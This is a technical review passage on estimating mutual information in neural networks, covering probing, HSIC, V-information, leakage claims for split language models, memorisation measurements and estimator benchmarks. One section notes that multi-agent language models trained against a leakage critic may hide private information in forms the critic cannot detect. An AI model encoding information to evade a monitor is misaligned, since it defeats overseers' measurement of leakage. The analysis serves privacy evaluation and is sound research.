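A control experiment shows why high mutual information with the labels is not evidence of learning. The researchers trained networks on randomly permuted labels and measured the networks' information about the true labels. For a narrow network on a seven-class task, this information fell from 1.95 to 1.41 bits. A wide network still had 2.43 of a possible 2.64 bits, although its accuracy on the true labels was only 15.9%, close to chance. Points of the same class lie near one another in this dataset, so any fine division of the input space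 carries information about the class.

### Substitutes for MI in language models

In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models solving mathematics problems. At each generated token, they compared the model's last-layer representation with its representation of the correct answer. They report "MI peaks" at no more than 5% of the steps, often at words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait". However, they calculated the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which is a different measure of dependence from mutual information.

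HSIC starts from a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two vectors. Qian and colleagues use

k(x,x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)),

which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. HSIC measures whether examples with similar X also tend to have similar Y. With this kernel and unlimited data, it is zero only when X and Y are independent, so a value reliably above zero is evidence of dependence.

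The size of HSIC, however, does not measure the amount of information. If Y is a copy of X, and X has m equally likely values that are all far apart, HSIC is (1/m)(1 − 1/m). With two values, HSIC is 0.25 and the MI is 1 bit. With 1,000 values, HSIC drops to 0.001 while the MI rises to 10 bits. HSIC also depends on σ, which Qian and colleagues chose by searching between 50 and 400. If the two values are only σ apart, HSIC is 0.04 instead of 0.25, but the MI is still 1 bit. A sudden peak may therefore mean only that the representations have moved farther apart. The scale is also unclear, because the published formula cannot exceed 1 with this kernel, yet the reported averages reach 4.0.

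The paper supports its interpretation with two theorems that relate a model's error rate to the true MI between its representations and the answer. But a well-posed mathematics question determines its answer, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a transformer's internal state almost always identifies the prompt. The true MI is therefore at its maximum before the model writes its first word of reasoning. One of the theorems would then imply that the model never makes a mistake, because the proof assumes that the model decodes its representations optimally, which real models don't.

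Their strongest finding, which doesn't depend on MI, is that preventing the models from generating words like "Wait" clearly reduced accuracy, while blocking the same number of other tokens had little effect.

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) estimated MI between discrete codes instead of the hidden states themselves, and drew more limited conclusions. They trained autoencoders to compress each block of hidden states into one code from a fixed list, from which a decoder approximately reconstructs the states. They estimated the MI between codes by counting how often each pair occurred, and divided the results by the largest value in the same experiment. They limit their claims to trends within a setting, because the MI between codes can't exceed the logarithm of the number of codes, and the compression discards information.

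In models trained on an artificial grammar, the code for the prompt had about a fifth as much MI with the model's state ten tokens later as with its state at the next token. Models trained to find paths through a graph showed no such steady decline, and on short paths the prompt's code had more MI with the second intermediate step than with the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task.

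The decline in MI describes the codes, not the full states. If a model always chooses the most probable token, its states over the prompt determine everything it writes next. The MI between those states and any later state then equals the later state's entropy, however far ahead it is. The decline shows which information survives compression into a single code. That information may matter most in the model's computation, but an autoencoder trained differently could keep other information.

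Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, make a stronger claim from a similar compression. They turn hidden states into strings of bits and add up the entropies of the individual bits. In Llama 3.2-1B, a small language model, this total was lower when the prompt contained more worked examples. They conclude that the model learns from examples by removing information. But the total equals the joint entropy only if the bits are independent. They checked the method on synthetic data where the bits were independent by construction, but for real states their training only encourages independence. Lower entropy in the bit strings also doesn't mean that the original states contain less information.

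### What a probe can guarantee

A label with few values avoids the problem of infinite MI, because I(Y;T) cannot exceed H(Y). Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as a way to estimate this quantity. A probe that assigns a probability to each label gives the same kind of lower bound as a decoder does for a secret of known entropy:

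I(Y;T) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy of the probe.

H(Y) now has to be estimated from the data, which is easy with a dozen labels and thousands of examples.

Pimentel and colleagues used a probe to test what BERT, an early language model, encodes about parts of speech. The English data have 16 tags with an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the probe's cross-entropy on 24,958 test words was 0.23 bits. The estimated lower bound on mutual information is therefore 3.38 bits, or 94% of the maximum.

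To turn this into a guarantee, we must allow for sampling error. Suppose the test words were independent, and the probe mixed in a 1% uniform guess to keep its loss on any word to at most 10.6 bits. Standard inequalities then give a total allowance of about 0.4 bits at 99% confidence, which leaves nearly 3 bits. Words in the same sentence are not independent, so the real allowance would be larger. The theorem's limit for this many samples is 36 bits, which has no effect here. It would restrict how large an H(Y) could be certified for a label with very many values, such as a whole passage.

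The best probe for estimating mutual information (MI) is the most accurate one, because it gives the tightest bound. Many researchers prefer simple probes because they worry that a powerful one might learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) therefore compared each probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a control task that assigns random labels to words. Pimentel and colleagues reply that, for MI, there is no difference between learning the task and finding the information. A probe tested on new data can predict the labels only from information in the representation.

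Comparing two such bounds is less safe. Pimentel and colleagues also probed fastText vectors, which depend only on the word and not on its context. BERT's representation identifies the word, so it must contain at least as much information about the part of speech. Yet in six of eleven languages the estimate for BERT was lower, by 0.13 bits in Turkish. They attribute this to the difficulty of training a good probe on limited data. The same caution applies to comparing layers. If a probe does better on a deeper layer computed only from the layer before it, the information must be easier to extract there, because the deeper layer can't contain more information about the label.

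### Information that is present but hard to extract

Pimentel and colleagues also raise an objection to their own approach. If BERT gives every sentence a different representation, its representations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do. A perfect probe would then measure a fact about language and reveal nothing about BERT. The result of Nikolaou and colleagues implies the same for a transformer with random weights. *Before the Choice* (2026) makes a similar point about signs of planning in deterministic models, whose hidden states cannot contain information absent from the complete input. It therefore requires a comparison with what one can reconstruct from the input. Pimentel and colleagues suggested studying "ease of extraction" instead, but did not define it.

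Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition. Choose a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average loss, −log of the probability given to the correct Y, that any member of V can reach when it has access to X. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest loss without X. The usable information, or V-information, is

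I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals ordinary MI. With a smaller family, it also depends on how the layer represents the information. Suppose a layer contains two independent fair bits, and the label is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The MI between the layer and the label is 1 bit, but the V-information for linear classifiers is zero because none of them achieves a lower expected log loss than guessing 50/50. If the next layer computes the label as a single number, the V-information rises to 1 bit while the MI stays the same.

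Computation can therefore create usable information, although the data processing inequality means it cannot increase MI. In an example from Xu and colleagues, decrypting an opponent's messages leaves their MI with the opponent's plans unchanged but makes the plans far easier to predict. V-information also depends on which variable is used to predict the other. For example, a one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert, so its input may provide much more usable information about its output than the output does about the input.

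V-information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that if the log-probabilities stay between −B and B, the error of an estimate from N samples is, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, at most

4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N).

The Rademacher complexity R measures how well the family can fit random noise, and for typical families it also shrinks as 1/√N. The guarantee has no logarithmic ceiling. This doesn't conflict with the theorem of McAllester and Stratos, because V-information can be larger than MI. In the earlier example of a 10,000-bit pseudorandom string and its copy, the MI is at most 128 bits, but the V-information is 10,000 bits if the predictors can copy a string but can't find the rule that generated it. With a small set of labels, the V-information cannot exceed the MI as long as V includes the prediction that always gives each label its true frequency. H_V(Y) then equals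 H(Y), so a lower bound on the V-information is also a lower bound on the MI.

The guarantee assumes that training finds the best predictor in the family V. This is realistic for linear classifiers, but *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) acknowledges that nothing ensures it for families as large as language models. The result also depends on the choice of V, so a report of usable information has to specify it. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of how audio models handle tone of voice, uses linear classifiers because the model's own output layer is linear. The probe can then separate information that the output layer could read directly from information in a more complicated form.

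Baselines clarify what the network itself contributes. Hewitt and colleagues (2021) train one probe on the word embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to words before considering context, and another on the embeddings together with a deeper layer. The difference between their losses is the usable information the layer adds. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) generalises this baseline to any information the researcher declares in advance and adds a ceiling, the accuracy the full input would allow. Compared with the baseline and ceiling, a probe score of 0.6 may be close to the best possible or barely above what the words alone provide.

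A model may not use information that a probe can easily extract from it. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026), a linear probe on the hidden states of Qwen3.8 27B sorted words into three levels of emphasis with a score of 66.7%, but the model could not properly identify the emphasised words when asked. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats probing as a test of whether information is available, not whether the model uses it. Testing for use requires an intervention. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes one such method, amnesic probing, which removes information about a property from the representation and measures how the model's behaviour changes.

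## Claims about what a model leaks or memorises

A privacy claim requires an upper bound on the MI between the secret and everything an attacker can see. Samples alone cannot provide a useful upper bound, even for a one-bit secret. Trustworthy upper bounds come from knowing how the system works, such as how much noise it adds or how it draws the secret.

### What a reading near zero means

A MINE estimate that is still 2 bits after allowing for sampling error supports the claim that at least 2 bits leak, but an estimate of zero is compatible with any amount of leakage.

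In the counterexample by Politis and Pappas, a critic that scores every pair 0 misses all 8 bits of a symbol sent in plain text. On the same channel, a critic that scores matching pairs 5.5 (ln 256) and mismatched pairs far below zero measures all 8. Training can easily produce a critic like the first one, for example if the network is too small or can't learn to read the form the secret takes.

The research programme under review combined its MINE estimates with a second kind, based on a probe's cross-entropy. Both are lower bounds, so two estimates near zero are no better evidence of privacy than one.

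### Five verdicts on privacy claims

Politis and Pappas's November 2026 reanalysis covers four experimental campaigns on split language models and two wider security claims. They give each privacy claim one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies | Example from the reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | A calibrated probe exceeds a limit set in advance | Probes for the type of the next byte beat their baseline by about 0.10 in all seven designs of a pilot, against a limit of 0.02 |
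| Non-detection | A calibrated attack stays within the limit | A decoder recovers 3.7% of tokens from intercepted traffic that a secret rotation has scrambled |
| Undetermined | Probes are missing or fail calibration | Six of 19 configurations in an exploratory campaign |
| Invalid | A fault makes the score measure something else | Labels were off by one position, so a test of recovering the current token measured prediction of the next one |
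| Out of scope | The claim covers an attacker or a setting that the test did not | A test of the activations sent to the server served as evidence for a protocol that also sends gradients |

To pass calibration, a probe must find the information in an unprotected control and find almost nothing when the labels are shuffled. The exploratory campaign required 24 probes, for three kinds of target, four channels and two families of defence. Only four passed, and all four read input bytes from gradients. No configuration could therefore be judged private. But the four working probes still established breaches in 13 of the 19 configurations, and repairing the other 20 probes could only have added more. The remaining six configurations failed because they harmed the model's performance or gained too little from the server's part of the model.

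Even a calibrated probe may miss what a defence leaves behind, because calibration shows only that the probe can read the unprotected signal. The rotation in the table multiplies each hidden state by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths and angles. A fixed rotation is invertible, so it doesn't change the MI with the text, and a server that holds the matrix can undo it. A decoder that processes one position at a time fails on the rotated states, but an attacker who knows some of the text can work out the rotation. In related tests, attacks of this kind needed roughly 260 to 620 known examples to recover half the tokens, depending on the layer.

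### Why samples cannot rule out a one-bit leak

The example from Pichler and colleagues showed that, for continuous variables, no finite number is a reliable upper bound on mutual information without assumptions. For a one-bit secret, mutual information can never exceed 1 bit, the secret's entropy. The question is whether samples can ever justify an upper bound below 1 bit.

Suppose the representation T is continuous, so no value repeats. An investigator has N paired samples of T and a secret bit S, and wants an upper bound U on the true MI that holds with probability at least 0.99, whatever the distribution. The following argument shows that U must be useless.

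1. Divide the possible values of T into a huge number of equally likely cells, and group the cells into M pairs.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide which cell stands for 0 and which for 1. Let S be the bit assigned to the cell that contains T. S is then a fair bit, and T determines it exactly, so the MI is 1 bit.
3. Draw N samples. If they all fall in different pairs of cells, the N bits are independent fair coin tosses that have nothing to do with the representations. The chance that any two samples share a pair is at most N²/(2M).
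4. The guarantee requires U to be at least 1 bit in 99% of samples for every possible assignment of bits to cells. The same is then true on average over all assignments.
5. Averaged over assignments, the samples look almost exactly like samples from a channel that leaks nothing. U must therefore also be at least 1 bit nearly 99% of the time for that channel.

With 10,000 samples and a trillion pairs of cells, the chance in step 3 is at most one in 20,000. So the upper bound for a perfectly private channel is almost always at least 1 bit, which the investigator knew before collecting any data.

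Such channels can be built in practice. For example, a device could attach a fresh random number to each message and use a keyed function of that number to decide whether to flip the secret bit. Anyone with the key can read the bit, but it looks random to everyone else.

Prior knowledge makes even a positive claim hard to guarantee. Suppose an attacker already has public text W about a patient, and the claim is that the activations T reveal something about the diagnosis S beyond what W reveals. This is a claim of conditional dependence. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) recounts a 2020 proof by Shah and Peters that a test which limits false alarms for every continuous distribution detects such dependence no better than chance. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves this for any W whose values never repeat, using the same resampling technique that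 limits lower bounds on MI. The reason is that fine details of W might determine both S and T, so that T adds nothing to W, and a sample in which no W occurs twice cannot rule this out. Testing becomes possible when W has only a few values, such as age groups.

### What can supply an upper bound

The argument above needs far more cells than samples, so it fails if the channel can send only a hundred different messages and each one recurs many times. Seyfried and Sen (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, derive how many samples are needed to distinguish zero MI from an MI of at least ε. The number depends only on ε and on how many values each variable can take. The channel itself must be limited to these values, because sorting a continuous representation into bins afterwards can hide a leak. Finite precision alone doesn't help much, since a layer of 4,096 16-bit numbers still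 has 2^65,536 possible patterns.

Noise of a known size also limits MI. If a device keeps the mean square of each coordinate at or below P, then adds independent Gaussian noise with variance σ², each coordinate can carry at most

½ ln(1 + P/σ²) nats.

This limit holds for every secret and every attacker, but it can be far too high to be useful. With 4,096 coordinates and noise as strong as the signal, the limit is about 1,420 nats. Lowering it to 1 nat requires noise with a standard deviation 45 times that of the signal, which may leave the server little usable signal.

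Gu, Ye and Liu (2026), in *From Prompts to Responses*, let training choose the noise. Their defence for split language models converts each representation into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every coordinate, then sends a random draw from the corresponding Gaussian. The average over inputs of

½ Σ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

is at least the MI between the input and the draw. As with the learned noise in the information-plane experiments, this is an average KL divergence, here from a standard Gaussian, and the device only has to estimate the average over inputs. If the design also keeps μ and σ within fixed limits, standard inequalities bound the error of that estimate. Gu and colleagues use the formula as a training penalty and judge the result by its resistance to attacks, so they do not offer it as a certificate.

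A privacy claim can instead rest on a limit on the attacker's computation. Suppose a device encrypts a random 10,000-bit message with a 128-bit key. Anyone who has the ciphertext and the key can recover the message, so at most 128 bits of uncertainty remain once the ciphertext is known. The MI between message and ciphertext is therefore at least 9,872 bits, although no practical attacker without the key can read any of the message. The message is private in terms of usable information, and the evidence for this is the difficulty of breaking the cipher. A test that required a small upper bound on MI would wrongly fail the system, because any valid upper bound must be at least 9,872 bits.

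### CLUB and other estimated upper bounds

Some estimators aim at an upper bound without knowing the channel. The best known is CLUB, the contrastive log-ratio upper bound. A network q learns to predict the secret s from the observation z, and the estimate is

E_true[ln q(s|z)] − E_shuffled[ln q(s|z)].

If q gives the exact probability of each secret, the CLUB estimate equals the MI plus the KL divergence of the shuffled pairs' distribution from that of the true pairs, so it is an upper bound on the MI. A learned q does not guarantee an upper bound. A network that ignores z gives the same average for true and shuffled pairs, which makes the estimate zero. CLUB can therefore give an estimate of zero for the channel that transmits one of 256 symbols unchanged, as MINE can.

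CLUB estimates can also be far too high. Zhou, Devroye and Günlü (2025), in *Feedback Lunch*, tested CLUB on codes meant to hide a 3-bit message from an eavesdropper. They rejected it as inaccurate because its estimates often exceeded 3 bits, the entropy of the message. The formula makes such values likely when the eavesdropper can read the message well. Suppose q gives the correct message a probability of 0.993 and each of the seven others 0.001. Most shuffled pairs then contribute the logarithm of 0.001, and the estimate is 8.7 bits. If these probabilities are correct, 8.7 bits is still a valid upper bound, but it is looser than the 3-bit bound known in advance.

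Heerklotz, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Estimation of Information Leakage for Secure Communication System Design*, also got CLUB estimates above the length of the secret, and capped them at that length. They attribute the excess to an inaccurate q, though an accurate one can produce it too. For privacy, underestimates do more harm. In their simulations, MINE and CLUB with a Gaussian q generally gave lower values than their own version of CLUB, which has a more flexible q. The gap was widest where the receiver's decoder made few errors. A decoder can only succeed if most of the message got through, so the lower values were underestimates. The underestimation was worst for long codes that scramble the message with a hash function, which makes the message harder for a network to learn but doesn't hide it from someone who knows the function.

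### Training against the leakage measure

In *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) use MINE both to reduce leakage and to measure it. Their systems pass a request through two to five language models in turn. Each model, or agent, has private context, such as internal policies, that its output should not reveal. Training alternates between two steps. The first improves a critic that estimates the MI between an agent's output and its private context, and the second trains the agents to lower that estimate while still doing the task.

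On medical questions, the average estimate fell from 0.54 to 0.06 with two agents based on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen-4B, and from 1.02 to 0.13 with five. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also prove that if the MI between each agent's output and its private context is at most ε, the final output of five agents has an MI of at most 31ε with all the private contexts together. A lower-bound estimate of 0.13 doesn't show that the true MI is at most 0.13, so using it as ε in the theorem gives no guarantee.

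The training makes a low reading even weaker evidence, because the agents can lower the penalty either by removing the private information or by expressing it in a form that the current critic cannot detect. A new critic trained on the finished system would be a better test, but a low reading from it would still not prove that the information is gone.

The attacks in the same study are separate evidence that the method helps. Attempts to extract sensitive information failed 82% of the time with two agents, up from 38%, and 71% of the time with five, up from 22%. On financial questions, the failure rate and the MI estimates were almost perfectly correlated, so the estimate may be a useful indicator of risk. But on medical questions, with five agents and an MI estimate of 0.13, 29% of attempts still succeeded.

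### A leak that the operator can calculate

The operator of a system can sometimes calculate leakage without a critic. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, designed a text generator that makes this possible. They form 128 overlapping subsets, called worlds, from 2,064 private records, and each record is in exactly 64 worlds. For each world they train an adapter, a small set of weights added to a frozen public model (GPT-2). The system chooses one world uniformly at random to be the real one, and the secret is which world it chose.

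The system generates each token as follows:

1. All 128 adapted models vote for a next token.
2. The system calculates how much the votes disagree, giving more weight to the worlds that the output so far makes more probable.
3. It adds Gaussian noise to the real world's vote, scaled so that this step reveals at most b nats about the secret. If the vote is unanimous, it adds no noise, because the token reveals nothing.
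4. It releases the token with the highest noisy score.
5. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each world.

Since the system knows the prior, every model's vote and the noise distribution, the updated probabilities are exact. Before any output, the uncertainty about the secret is ln 128, or 4.85 nats. Afterwards, it is the entropy of the updated probabilities, so

I = ln 128 − average remaining entropy.

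This is the MI between the secret and the system's internal record, which includes the noisy votes. Users see only the tokens, so they learn at most this much. Only the average over sessions has to be estimated. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani simulated 100 sessions of 4,096 tokens at each of three settings of b, and estimated the leakage at about 17% of the step-by-step limit. For b = 2^−16, the limit for a session is 0.0625 nats, so the estimated leakage is roughly 0.01 nats. One likely reason for the gap is that the limit adds b for every token, while the models voted unanimously at 83% of positions in a separate test with similar settings.

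The estimate has sampling error, and 100 sessions are too few for a strict guarantee at this scale. Hoeffding's inequality alone would leave a margin of 0.8 nats at 99% confidence. The guarantee comes from the proof that each token leaks at most b. At the strictest setting, b = 2^−32, a million tokens leak at most 0.00023 nats. If the total leakage is I nats, an attacker's chance of correctly guessing whether a given record belongs to the real world rises above its prior value by at most √(I/2), which here means from 50% to at most 51.08%.

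This hides which world is real, which is a narrower guarantee than protecting the text of the records. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani forced all 64 worlds that contained a planted phrase to reproduce it. At a strict setting, an attacker could not tell whether the real world was one of them. The system still produced the phrase, about equally often whether or not the real world contained it, because the two options had equal support and noise largely decided between them. The output can therefore include the phrase while revealing almost nothing about membership.

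### Models trained on random strings

To test memorisation, Morris and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each sequence carries 704. A model that assigns a sequence the probability p can compress it to about −log₂ p bits. The number of bits saved, relative to 704, is the amount of information the model has stored about that sequence.

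They increased the number of sequences until the total saving stopped growing, and took the highest total as the model's capacity. Across models of about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, the average was 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit precision. The measured value is a lower bound because a better training method might store more. Each parameter of a 16-bit model can hold at most 16 bits, so the model's true capacity lies between the measured value and 16 bits per parameter.

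The logarithmic limit does not apply here because the entropy of the data is known by construction. A model that has never seen a random dataset has at most a 2^−20 chance, about one in a million, of compressing it by 20 bits or more. The models in these experiments compress their datasets by millions of bits, so one trained model is enough to rule out luck.

The number of bits per parameter depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach with random labels instead of random sequences and found about 0.78 bits per parameter for its transformers. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the original design to LoRA adapters, which people often share without the base model. On a small model, the adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 when all the model's weights were trained.

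In these tests too, a reading of zero doesn't mean nothing is stored. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter for the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B on 3,200 random sequences and measured 2.22 bits per parameter. With 6,400 sequences, the reading was zero. Before training, encoding a random sequence with the base model takes about 1,068 bits, because the model assigns higher probability to ordinary text. The measure counts nothing until the adapter brings this below 704 bits, and with too many sequences, the adapter doesn't bring any of them below that threshold.

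Tan and colleagues also planted random secrets in the training data for an ordinary task. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains directly on the correct answers, with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards the model's own answers when they are correct. With supervised fine-tuning, the model stored 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit number that appeared once in the training set, and 23.8 bits when the number appeared 16 times. With GRPO, the measured storage was zero for every secret, including the two-digit ones. However, the code length of the two-digit secrets fell slightly, and most for the one the model had guessed correctly most often during training. GRPO therefore seems to have left a faint trace that the measure does not count.

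Tan and colleagues caution that measuring stored bits does not establish what a particular attacker can extract. An adapter may store a number that no practical prompt can extract.

### Average leakage and the worst case

MI is an average over secrets and outputs, so it can be small even when a few people's secrets are fully exposed. Suppose a service normally reveals nothing, but once in a million uses it publishes the user's 20-bit secret in full. The MI is 0.00002 bits, which means an attacker's success rate, averaged over all users, can rise by at most 0.3 percentage points.

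The same is true of average results on memorisation. Morris and colleagues measured how well an attacker can tell from a model's loss whether a text was in its training data. For a model with 124 million parameters, the attack's F1 score, which is lowered by both missed texts and false alarms, was 98% after training on 1.5 million sequences and 53% after 13.6 million. They treat 50% as random guessing, and conclude that such attacks should fail on the average text for modern language models, which train on far more data per parameter. An unusual text that appears many times in the training data may still be easy to detect, as the repeated secrets in the adapter experiment suggest.

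Differential privacy limits the worst case instead. In its strictest form, adding or removing one person's record may change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. If the person's presence is independent of the other records, this also limits the MI between that presence and the output to at most ε nats. The service that publishes one secret in a million fails this test for every finite ε, because some outputs are possible only with a particular secret. A common, weaker form adds an allowance δ for rare failures, and the service could pass it with a δ of one in a million. A user therefore needs to know both ε and δ to judge the protection.

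## How benchmarks with known mutual information are built, and what they found

An MI estimate doesn't show how far it is from the true value, so researchers test estimators on artificial data whose true MI they can calculate. They can calculate it because they choose how X and Y depend on each other, but every way of doing this rests on an assumption that can fail. In the broadest comparison so far, from July 2026, Foresti and colleagues found that no class of estimator was best on every task. The diffusion method MINDE did well on 64-dimensional Gaussians, but on an easier task with only 100 pairs it estimated 360 nats when the true value was 8.

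### Distributions with a formula

Most tests use correlated Gaussians. If X and Y are jointly Gaussian vectors, one can rotate and rescale each of them until every coordinate of X correlates with at most one coordinate of Y. The remaining correlations ρᵢ are the canonical correlations, and

I(X;Y) = −½ Σ ln(1 − ρᵢ²).

For twenty-five independent Gaussian pairs, each with a correlation of 0.8, an exact formula gives a mutual information of about 12.8 nats. But doing well on this test is weak evidence that an estimator can handle other kinds of dependence. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) estimates the correlations ρᵢ from the sample and puts them into the same formula, so a neural network that does well may have learned only the linear relationships that CCA also finds.

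A few other distributions also have formulas for the MI. If X is uniform between 0 and 1, and Y is X plus independent uniform noise between −ε and ε, the MI is ε − ln(2ε) for any ε below ½, which gives 1.71 nats for ε = 0.1. The MI is harder to estimate for Student distributions, which are made by dividing two independent Gaussian variables by the same random number. An extreme X then tends to come with an extreme Y, although neither can be used to predict the other's sign. In the heaviest-tailed standard case, the shared divisor produces an MI of 0.22 nats.

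### Distorting the variables

Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Normal*, built 40 tasks from Gaussian, Student and uniform variables, many by distorting X and Y separately. They prove that a continuous map of either variable leaves MI unchanged if it never sends two points to the same place, even if it adds dimensions. One map turns Gaussian variables into uniform ones, and another lengthens the tails by raising each value's magnitude to the power 1.5. A "Swiss roll" curls a line segment in the plane, and a spiral rotates each point by an angle that grows with the square of its distance from the origin.

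The benchmark's MI label stays exact as long as the map is one-to-one both in theory and when computed. Rounding can merge points that a distortion has squeezed close together, which makes the true MI lower than the label.

Building benchmarks by distorting Gaussians also limits the kinds of dependence they can contain. The ideal critic score for a pair is also called its pointwise MI. *On the Properties and Estimation of Pointwise Mutual Information Profiles* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) proves that smooth invertible distortions preserve the whole distribution of these scores, not just their average. For Gaussians, the distribution is symmetric around the MI, and its variance is the sum of the ρᵢ². The scores for a single pair of Gaussian variables therefore have a variance below 1, even after such a distortion. Many other kinds of dependence have a different distribution of scores,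 so distorting a Gaussian this way cannot produce them.

Mixing distributions gets around this. For example, if X and Y are independent within each of two clusters, each cluster has zero MI. If the clusters are far apart along a diagonal, an equal mixture of them has ln 2 (about 0.69) nats, because either X or Y is enough to identify the cluster. More generally, when clusters overlap in neither X nor Y, the mixture's MI is the weighted average of the clusters' MIs plus the entropy of the weights. There is generally no formula for clusters that do overlap.

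Czyż and colleagues then estimate the MI by Monte Carlo. They draw pairs from the mixture, calculate each pair's pointwise MI from the known densities, and average the results. If the pointwise values have a standard deviation of 1 nat, a million draws give a standard error of 0.001 nats. The logarithmic limit does not apply, because the densities are known and only an average has to be estimated. The result is still an approximation, unlike the exact Gaussian formula.

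Mutual information can be hard to estimate even for small mixtures. Czyż and colleagues found that CCA detected no mutual information in four tasks with at most 1.5 nats and 5,000 pairs each. No estimator solved the Waves task, a mixture of twelve Gaussians with a distorted X.

### Images and text with a known answer

In one design that Foresti and colleagues describe, low-dimensional Gaussian variables determine the shapes of rectangles or blurred blobs in pictures. Two pictures have the same MI as the variables behind them if those variables can be recovered exactly from the pictures. Rounding the variables when drawing the pictures would break this condition. For example, a blob centred on a whole pixel of a 32-by-32 grid has only 1,024 possible positions, so its position can carry at most 6.9 nats.

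Real images need another approach. In *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets*, Kyungeun Lee and Wonjong Rhee pair images or texts that belong to the same class. Suppose we draw one of ten digits with equal probability, then independently pick two handwritten images of it, X and Y.

1. Once we know the digit C, X reveals nothing more about Y. All their shared information passes through C, so I(X;Y) is at most H(C), which is ln 10, or 2.3 nats.
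2. Suppose a classifier can read the digit from either image without error. Reading is a form of processing and cannot increase MI. Both readings equal C, so I(X;Y) is at least the MI of C with itself, which is H(C).
3. The two limits coincide, so the MI is exactly 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits.

Lee and Rhee acknowledge in an appendix that no error-free classifier exists for practical and interesting problems. The true MI is at least H(C) − H(C|X) − H(C|Y), which bounds the effect of classification errors. If the best classifier is wrong 1% of the time, Fano's inequality limits each subtracted term to 0.08 nats, so the true MI lies between 2.15 and 2.30 nats. With a 10% error rate, it could be as low as 1.2 nats. The label "2.3 nats" is therefore close to the truth for clean digits but doubtful for images that are hard to classify.

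Their second justification is that an InfoNCE estimate is on average at or below the MI, so if the estimate reaches H(C), the MI must be H(C). The argument is valid apart from sampling error, but it uses one of the estimators under test to establish the correct answer, and it works only where that estimator succeeds.

Lee and Rhee vary the MI by using two equally likely classes and sometimes drawing Y from the class that X does not belong to. If this happens 10% of the time, the MI is 0.53 bits, as in a channel that flips a bit 10% of the time. Tiling four independent digits into one image multiplies the MI by four. With ten classes, one can redraw Y's label at random in some pairs, which gives an MI of 1 nat when the labels still match 69% of the time.

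Foresti and colleagues extend the pairing to continuous properties. They draw two correlated brightness levels and apply each to a separate image. The images have the same MI as the levels if each level can be recovered exactly from its finished image. This condition fails if a dim original made brighter can look the same as a bright original left unchanged.

The most realistic-looking pairs come from learned invertible networks, called flows. Hashmani, Pettee and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Datasets with Controllable Mutual Information*, start with two correlated Gaussian vectors of 3,072 numbers each. One flow turns the first vector into a photo-like picture of a car, and another turns the second into one of a frog. Because flows are invertible, the formula for the MI of the Gaussian vectors also gives the MI of the pictures, provided that numerical errors and pixel rounding do not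 break the invertibility. The dependence between the pictures is unlike anything in nature, since in the main test it comes entirely from a single random number spread evenly over all 3,072 coordinates.

### What the 2023 and 2024 tests found

Nearest-neighbour estimators need no training. The best known is KSG, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, who published it in 2004. It works as follows:

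1. For each pair, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other pairs. The distance between two pairs is the larger of their distances in X and in Y.
2. Count how many other points are closer than this in X alone, nₓ, and in Y alone, n_y.
3. Calculate ψ(k) + ψ(N) minus the average of ψ(nₓ + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1), where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers.

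If X and Y are independent, many points are close in X but far apart in Y, so the counts are large and the terms roughly cancel. If X nearly determines Y, points close in X are also close in Y, so the counts are small and the estimate is high.

With 10,000 pairs per task, Czyż and colleagues found KSG accurate in low dimensions but poor when only a few of many coordinates were informative. In one set of tasks, two coordinates of X each had a correlation of 0.8 with a coordinate of Y, and the rest were noise. The total MI was 1.02 nats. KSG recovered about 70% of it with five coordinates on each side and 10% with 25, because the noise coordinates dominate the distances used to find nearest neighbours. Critic-based estimators were much more stable, because a critic can learn to ignore irrelevant coordinates.

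Gaussian tests overstated the accuracy of every method. In a separate test where each variable had three coordinates, critics were accurate up to about 5 nats on Gaussian data but only up to about 2 nats after the spiral distortion. All the estimators did poorly on Student distributions, and shortening the tails only partly helped. CCA did well even on mildly distorted Gaussians and needed very few samples, but it failed on the spiral.

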